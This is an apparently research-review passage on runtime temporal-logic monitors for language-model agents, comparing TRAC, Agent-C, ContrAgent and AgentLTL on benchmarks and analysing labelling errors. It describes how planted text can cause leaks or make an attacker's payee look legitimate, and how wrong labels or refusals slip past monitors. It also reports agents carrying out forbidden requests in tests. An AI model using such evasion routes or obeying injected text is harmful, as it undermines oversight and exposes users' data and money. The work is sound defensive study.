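Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, which fits the first two environments better than the third, IPC-Trucks. More than one label in five was wrong there, and a stronger model barely helped. The small Qwen-7B scored 0.77 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.78. The paper doesn't explain the lower scores, but they are possibly because many of the rules concern the state of the truck, such as which loading areas are free, and a labeller has to work this out from all the earlier loading and unloading. Stronger models released since then may do better.

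Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives, which affect a monitor's verdict differently. If secrets leak at one step in a hundred, a labeller that marks every step "no leak" is 99% accurate but never detects a leak.

Code can also mislabel steps. Kekatos and colleagues sort tools into classes by keywords in their names. On 54 hand-labelled tool names, this method had 90% precision and 84% recall. An early version treated "ack" in a tool name as a sign of approval, so it mislabelled unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Such a false approval can suppress an alarm. Kekatos and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, using the same formulas with four different assignments of tools to classes. The share of harmless runs that triggered an alarm ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%, depending on the assignment.

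An exact test can also measure the wrong thing. Elkoussy and Perez checked whether an agent's answers rested on evidence it had retrieved, using a rule that every identifier, file path and number in the answer must appear in some tool result. They compared this rule with a language-model judge, which decided whether the trace supported every factual claim in the answer. Over 1,917 runs, 20.9% of answers passed the rule and 6.4% passed the judge. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but because most answers failed both, chance alone would produce almost as much agreement.

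Going by Elkoussy and Perez's figures, only about 2.5% of answers passed both the rule and the judge, so more than half of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the rule. These figures don't support their conclusion that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Elkoussy and Perez also acknowledge a loophole in the rule. An agent that refuses to answer mentions no identifiers, so its refusal passes automatically.

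### What one wrong label can do

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's conclusive verdicts are correct if its labelling function assigns every relevant proposition and no incorrect ones. Otherwise, the verdict is still correct for the labelled trace, but that trace may not match what the agent did.

Each row of the next table changes a single label in the example run.

| Labelling error | Formula | Result with correct labels | Result with the error |
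|---|---|---|---|
| leak missed at step 7 | G ¬leak | violated at step 7 | inconclusive at step 8 |
| leak added at step 2 | G ¬leak | violated at step 7 | violated at step 2 |
| ok missed at step 3 | ¬del U ok | satisfied at step 3 | violated at step 4 |
| ans missed at step 4 | G(req → F≤3 ans) | violated at step 8 | violated at step 4 |
| ans added at step 6 | G(req → F≤3 ans) | violated at step 8 | inconclusive at step 8 |
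| ans added at step 6 | G(req → F ans) | request open at step 8 | no request open at step 8 |

Wrongly labeling step 6 as an answer turns F ans into true, and the monitor discards the obligation. Correct labels on later steps cannot restore it, so the customer waits and no report mentions the request. The missed leak is just as hard to notice, because it leaves the same residual, G ¬leak, as a clean run.

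Even a small error rate per step can cause many false alarms over long runs. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks a leak at 1% of steps, independently of other steps. A clean run of n steps then avoids a false alarm with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 100 steps this is about 0.37, so the monitor wrongly reports G ¬leak as violated in about 63% of clean runs. Keeping false alarms to 1% of such runs would require an error rate of at most about one step in 10,000. Real errors tend to cluster, since a labeller that mistakes a dummy key for a real one will probably do so each time the key appears. At the same 1% error rate, clustered errors fall in fewer runs, so fewer than 63% of clean runs would raise a false alarm.

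In the example rules, extra leak, del or req labels and missing ok or ans labels can raise a false alarm but cannot hide a violation, because they make the rules harder to satisfy. The opposite errors can hide a violation but cannot raise a false alarm. An engineer who mainly fears missed violations can therefore tell the labeller to mark a leak when in doubt, but an approval only when certain. This doesn't work for a proposition that one rule requires and another forbids. If the company also forbids answers after a leak, a false ans label can hide an unanswered request or raise a false alarm.

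### Resets, thresholds and degrees of belief

Resetting the monitor lets it continue after a false alarm, but the operator still receives the false report. At an error rate of 1%, a clean 100-step run produces one false report on average. A reset also does not restore an obligation that a wrong label has already discharged.

Requiring several labellers to agree can make such errors rarer. If three labellers each mark a false leak at 1% of steps, and the monitor accepts a leak only when at least two agree, the rate falls to about 0.03% per step. The share of clean 100-step runs with a false alarm falls from 63% with one labeller to about 3%. These figures assume that the labellers err independently, which is unlikely if all three are copies of one model reading the same misleading text. A stricter threshold also misses more real leaks. If each labeller independently overlooks 10% of leaks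 and the monitor requires all three to agree, it misses 27% of them.

Another approach is to keep the uncertainty in the logic. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace true and false with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for a proposition and s against it, and the usual constant of 2, the values are

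- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eight observations for a proposition and none against give an opinion with a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The monitor combines these opinions from step to step. It treats an "eventually" formula as satisfied once belief is high enough, and an "always" formula as refuted once disbelief is high enough. The user chooses the thresholds and the method of combining opinions.

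This suits repeated observations of one lasting fact, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, better than it suits single events. Suppose each of the first six steps of the example run supplies eight observations that nothing leaked, step 7 supplies eight observations of a leak, and the monitor adds up all the evidence. The combined disbelief in ¬leak is 8/58, or 0.14, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would not report a violation, even though one leak is enough to violate G ¬leak. Herd and colleagues mention a different reading, in which each step has its own uncertain truth value, but do not develop it. Their logic also leaves out until, so it cannot express ¬del U ok.

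### Rules about a particular object

Even with perfect labels, ¬del U ok lets an approval for file A permit the deletion of file B. A team could define a new proposition, "the agent deletes a file that nobody approved", but then the labelling code would have to do the whole check.

In first-order temporal logic, the formula itself can require an approval for the same file. With O for "at this step or earlier", the rule is

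G ∀f (delete(f) → O approve(f)).

AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, handles such variables by substitution. It collects the relevant values in the trace, here A and B, and makes one copy of the formula for each. The copy for A holds and the copy for B fails, which also identifies B as the file that violated the rule. Nested quantifiers can express relations between objects, but two quantifiers that each range over 100 files would produce 10,000 copies.

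Kekatos and colleagues use MonPoly, an existing monitor that reads a log of events with values and timestamps. Its logic can also express time limits. One of their policies requires consent within the 24 hours before a data export, so an export 12 hours after consent is allowed and one after 48 hours is a violation. They wrote the logs for this test themselves because the benchmarks they studied have no timestamps.

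Missing events are a problem for any logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined contains an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and has no later opportunity to approve anything. On these runs, a rule requiring approval for every deletion is equivalent to a ban on deletions.

An attacker can also cause wrong labels. Another rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested allows a transfer only to a known payee, meaning one that appeared earlier in the account data. They planted a line of text that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account. This made the payee count as known in 94.0% of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged. They then changed the label so that a payee counts as known only if it appears in the response to a lookup that the agent made. With this change, the rule flagged all 403 runs despite the planted line.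 This version would not stop an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup.

### Several agents without a shared order of events

When several agents work at once and exchange messages, their steps may have no single order that all of them can observe. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) evaluates rules using only the events visible to the agent making the decision. An event is visible to an agent if it is the agent's own or if a chain of messages could have carried news of it to the agent.

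In Bollig's main example, a Committer decides whether to merge a change to a program after a TestRunner and a Security agent have checked it. Part of the rule is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

The operator @TestRunner moves to the latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer. The operator S ("since") is evaluated over the TestRunner's own history up to that event. The formula is true if the tests passed at some point and the status has been neither "failed" nor "pending" since. A separate condition, @TestRunner.candidate = candidate, checks that the result is for the version now up for merging.

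Each agent computes these values locally:

1. It keeps a vector clock, which holds the number of visible events for every agent.
2. It also stores the value of each subformula, and of the variables the rules need, at the latest visible event of every agent.
3. It attaches this information to every message it sends.
4. The receiver copies the entries for any agent about which the sender has newer information, then evaluates the formulas at its own current event.

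Bollig proves that the computed value always matches the formula's meaning at that event, and checked the core of the proof in the proof assistant Lean. For the code-review rule, the monitor took between 0.05 and 0.07 milliseconds per event, not counting the time to send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

The correct value can still permit a bad merge. Suppose a later test fails, but the report has not arrived when the Committer decides. The latest visible result is a pass, so the rule allows the merge. A monitor with a central log ordered by sending time would have blocked it. Bollig's evaluation is right for judging whether the Committer followed the rule with the information it had, but an auditor who wants to know whether a faulty version was merged needs the combined logs.

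The proof also assumes that each agent's recorded status is correct. If the TestRunner wrongly records a pass, it sends that value with its messages, and every agent that receives them evaluates its own rules using the wrong value.

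## How well have these monitors worked on language-model agents?

We don't need experiments to show that a progression-based monitor's conclusive verdicts are right if its labels are right. Experiments are useful for other questions, such as whether a language model could do the same job without a monitor, or whether an agent can still finish its work when a monitor blocks some of its calls.

### Monitors against language-model judges

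The obvious alternative to a temporal monitor is to give a language model the log and the rules and ask it which steps broke them. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with TRAC in IPC-Trucks, TextWorld and ScienceWorld. Several language models first acted as agents, with instructions to follow the rules, and produced the logs. Four kinds of auditor then had to find every violation:

- a judge with the log and the rules in English;
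- a judge that also had one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule;
- a judge that had the examples and the correct propositions for every step;
- TRAC, in the variant that resets, with a language model as its labelling function.

The score was F1, averaged over 40 runs. F1 combines precision (the share of reports that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the auditor reports). TRAC scored highest in all three environments, and it scored higher with a small model as its labeller than the largest models did as judges. The paper shows these scores in charts, without exact values. The models tested were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini from 2024, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025.

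The reference answers came from running TRAC itself with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge could also lose points by reading a rule differently. The resets could add to the judge's disadvantage because they can turn a permitted step into a violation, as with the approved deletion in the example run. One ScienceWorld rule requires the agent to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. If that rule's formula uses the until operator, a judge could lose points for correctly finding no violation. The comparison also doesn't test whether the rules were worth having, since every auditor received the same ones.

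Giving the judges correct propositions did not reliably raise their scores, which suggests that their main difficulty was tracking the order of events.

A second set of tests isolated that difficulty. Each step of an artificial trace described a random animal, shape, colour and number, and a model had to decide whether the whole trace satisfied a formula. The simple formula, F(A ∧ X F B), means that A happens at some step and B at a later one. The complex formula allowed 16 different sequences of events. Half the traces satisfied the formula, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and each setting had 40 samples across 10 random seeds.

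With the simple formula, smaller models began to fail when A and B were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy eventually fell close to chance as the gap grew. Frontier models stayed accurate up to the maximum gap of 1,000 steps, but with the complex formula their accuracy also fell as the gap grew. The pattern was similar when a model had to check up to 20 constraints at once, or when each step described more objects. Rewording the rule more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably improve accuracy.

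These models had to answer without tools. A judge that can run code could write a short program to check the order of events, but that program would itself be a monitor. Newer models may also handle longer traces.

### Acting before a violation

TRAC's predictive version samples three steps ahead and, if a violation looks likely, resamples the output, adds a reminder to the prompt or switches models. Alamdari and colleagues tested each intervention in 40 runs per environment and compared it with an unmonitored agent that saw the rules at every step. They measured violations with perfect labels and task performance by the agent's reward.

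For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions lowered the violation rate without significantly reducing reward. This is weaker evidence than a consistent gain from a single method, because an operator would need to know beforehand which intervention to use. The experiment also left out agents so capable that they rarely broke a rule, so it doesn't show how much they would benefit.

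The samples include no new input to the agent during the predicted steps. If the web page at step 6 of the example run contains the hidden text that causes the leak, a prediction made at step 5 therefore cannot account for that text.

No finite continuation can violate a liveness property such as F done, so the predicted risk of a violation is zero even if the agent is hopelessly stuck. The definition lets the user predict another pattern of verdicts instead, such as three more steps without done, but that amounts to setting a deadline.

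Xiao and colleagues describe another predictive system, ProbGuard, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues published in 2025. It estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent and intervenes when the risk reaches a threshold. Unlike a logical verdict, such an estimate can't be checked against a single run. After step 6 of the example run, the LTL₃ verdict on G ¬leak is inconclusive, while a probabilistic monitor might put the chance of a leak at 30%. Neither a leak at step 7 nor a clean run would show whether that estimate was accurate. An engineer would have to collect many such warnings and see whether leaks followed about 30% of them. The estimate could also become wrong if the company switched to a different language model, whereas a bad prefix violates the property whichever agent produced it.

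A probability can be informative about an eventuality that has not yet been satisfied, such as F done ("the task is eventually done"). If only 2% of earlier agents finished their task after repeating the same failed search 20 times, an operator has a good reason to stop an agent that has done the same, even though its trace does not refute F done.

### Blocking calls during a run

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which checks each tool call before it runs. It translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules, a satisfiability test that plain progression omits. If none could, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call. With open-weight models, it can keep part of the generated text, but with closed models it has to prompt again.

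The test used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The next table compares Agent-C with unguarded agents, DynaGuard and the agent rule engine AgentSpec. Conformance is the percentage of runs in which the agent broke no rule. Utility is the percentage in which it broke no rule and completed the task. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Agent's model | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
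|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100.0 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100.0 | 73.6 | 100.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100.0 | 80.5 | 100.0 | 43.5 |

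Agent-C's perfect conformance follows almost directly from its design, since it lets a call through only if the solver approves it, so the result mainly confirms that the program works. The utility figures are more interesting because a guard can easily make an agent useless. DynaGuard doubled Qwen3-32B's conformance in retail but cut its utility by more than half. Agent-C raised utility for all three models, although AgentSpec did slightly better with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. Some of Agent-C's gain comes from how utility is defined, because an agent gets no credit for completing a task by breaking a rule.

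Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which a simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in either setting. Zero out of 17 is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16% on similar attacks. These tasks also seem to affect the paper's headline result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a rise in conformance from 77.4% to 100%, because 77.4% matches an average over the ordinary and adversarial tasks together.

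Agent-C's checks take time. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without a guard.

ContrAgent checks calls much faster because it uses progression instead of a solver. Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains with written procedures that permit some requests and forbid others. Two of the researchers work at the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, as the agent and ran 40 tasks per domain, with three trials.

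| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second language model was as strict as ContrAgent on forbidden tasks, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. When Xiao and colleagues switched to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's share of completed tasks fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor cannot help when the agent cannot work out the next step.

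The check itself took a median of about 0.1 milliseconds per call on a laptop, with 38 to 65 contracts loaded. On the slowest of the four benchmarks, the median was 0.6 milliseconds.

How a monitor responds to a violation also affects the result. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on artificial procedures that require between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools have names like "tool_a" and do simple arithmetic, so an agent can succeed only by following the procedure. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, AgentLTL only scored the finished run. In "block-and-warn", it blocked a violating call but allowed it if the agent repeated it. In "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

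The compliance score was the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied. Block-and-warn raised it for five of the seven models, with the largest gains for the weakest ones, and slightly lowered it for two strong models. Soft-block produced the lowest score of the three settings for four models. Elkoussy and Perez explain that ending the run prevents the agent from recovering. It also leaves the remaining required calls unmade, and the score counts these as missing, so the enforcement itself causes part of the measured non-compliance.

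### Replaying recorded runs

Replaying old logs costs less than running agents and allows larger samples. Xiao and colleagues replayed their SOPBench contracts over recorded runs by 23 models. For 19 of the models, the contracts flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs. They caught only 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 52 of 95 unsafe runs. The monitor evaluated its formulas correctly. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts, because replacing the most influential label with a perfect one raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points.

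A monitor's rate of false alarms depends heavily on what information it has about the task. On AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in tool results, ContrAgent blocks a consequential call if its target came from a tool result and the task has no legitimate use for it. In recorded runs by 22 models, this lowered the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. By contrast, Kekatos and colleagues flagged at least 26% of the harmless runs in their replay.

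Much of the gap between the two studies probably exists because ContrAgent took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task. A company's monitor would have no reference solution for a new customer request. The studies also used different rules and counted errors differently. Xiao and colleagues also report a version that lets through only 1.7% of attacks, but they derived its rules from the attacks they tested it on, and they call it a diagnostic.

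A recording cannot show what the agent would have done if a monitor had blocked one of its calls. It might have found a permitted way to finish the task, given up, or tried the attack through another tool. In the AgentDojo replay, Xiao and colleagues count the attack as stopped and the task as failed once a call is blocked. Recordings also lack events that the benchmark did not allow. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so they cannot show how often a rule requiring approval would delay an agent whose user was available to give it.

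### Following the rules and being safe

Perfect conformance means that no run broke a written rule, but a run can follow every rule and still do harm. The ContrAgent results include examples of this, as well as runs that broke a rule without obvious harm.

Xiao and colleagues scored 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that judges a run by the final state of a database. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 60% of retail tasks, 36% of airline tasks and 25% of telecom tasks in all four attempts. When an attempt counted only if it also broke none of 37 policy rules, all three shares fell to zero.

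Almost all of this came from one rule, which forbids an agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. A company may have good reasons for the rule, but breaking it is less serious than refunding money to the wrong account. The 37 rules also leave out parts of the policy that depend on facts in the database, so a run could satisfy every rule and still break the policy.

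Some attacks in the AgentDojo results caused harm without violating a rule. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others got it to write what the attacker wanted in its reply. The remaining 18% used tool calls whose arguments were all legitimate values.

On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent reached an F1 of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for humans. It caught 87% of the unsafe records, using rules based on the benchmark's list of risk types. AgentAuditor, a language-model judge that can look up earlier cases, did better. Xiao and colleagues explain that the records ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of what the messages meant, which a check of tool calls cannot determine.

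Compliance scores can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 short examples. Half the reward was for compliance, and the other half was for a correct answer and similarity to a reference run. On procedures the model had not seen in training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. Because the reward combined these three parts, the result doesn't show how much the temporal rules contributed. The rules also came from one reference run per task, so an agent that found another valid order of calls could lose points.

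### How much of the evidence concerns liveness?

Very little of it does. The table shows which rules each study tested and what happened to obligations still open when the run ended.

| Study | Safety rules | Rules that require a future event | Obligation still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alamdari and colleagues, auditing | all 36 | 4, with deadlines of one to four steps | stays inconclusive |
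| Alamdari and colleagues, interventions in IPC-Trucks and ScienceWorld | all 23 | 4, all due at the next step | stays inconclusive |
| Kamath and colleagues | all the rules they discuss from the experiments | possible in the rule language | the run ends with an error status |
| Xiao and colleagues | no full list published | possible in the rule language | counts as failed |
| Elkoussy and Perez | forbidden calls and some ordering rules, generated for each task | required calls, generated for each task | counts as violated |

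In the counts for TRAC, "package 2 before package 1" is treated as a weak until, which does not require either delivery to happen. Rules such as "if you take an item, examine it in the next step" require a future event, but their deadlines make them safety properties. The rules from Kekatos and colleagues described earlier, on approvals, payees and consent, depend only on what has already happened, so they are safety properties too.

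The violations that Kamath and colleagues describe in their Agent-C experiments are all calls that the agent should not have made, such as opening an order before identifying the customer. Agent-C's language can also require a later call, such as closing every file the agent opens. If the model tries to stop before making a required call, Agent-C can end the run with an error status. The theorem guarantees compliance only for runs that end without an error status.

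Alamdari and colleagues used formulas without deadlines, including the response pattern G(P → F S), in their tests on artificial traces. But those tests measured how well language models judge a complete trace and did not involve TRAC.

AgentLTL's experiments come closest to testing eventualities, because an agent that omits a required call loses points. Each run has a budget of 10d + 10 tool calls at difficulty level d, which is 20 calls at the easiest level and 60 at the hardest. A required call still missing at that horizon counts as a violation, whether the agent stopped early or ran out of budget. An operator choosing a horizon would need to know how many of the missing calls the agent would have made with a larger budget, but the compliance score does not separate those from calls it would never have made.
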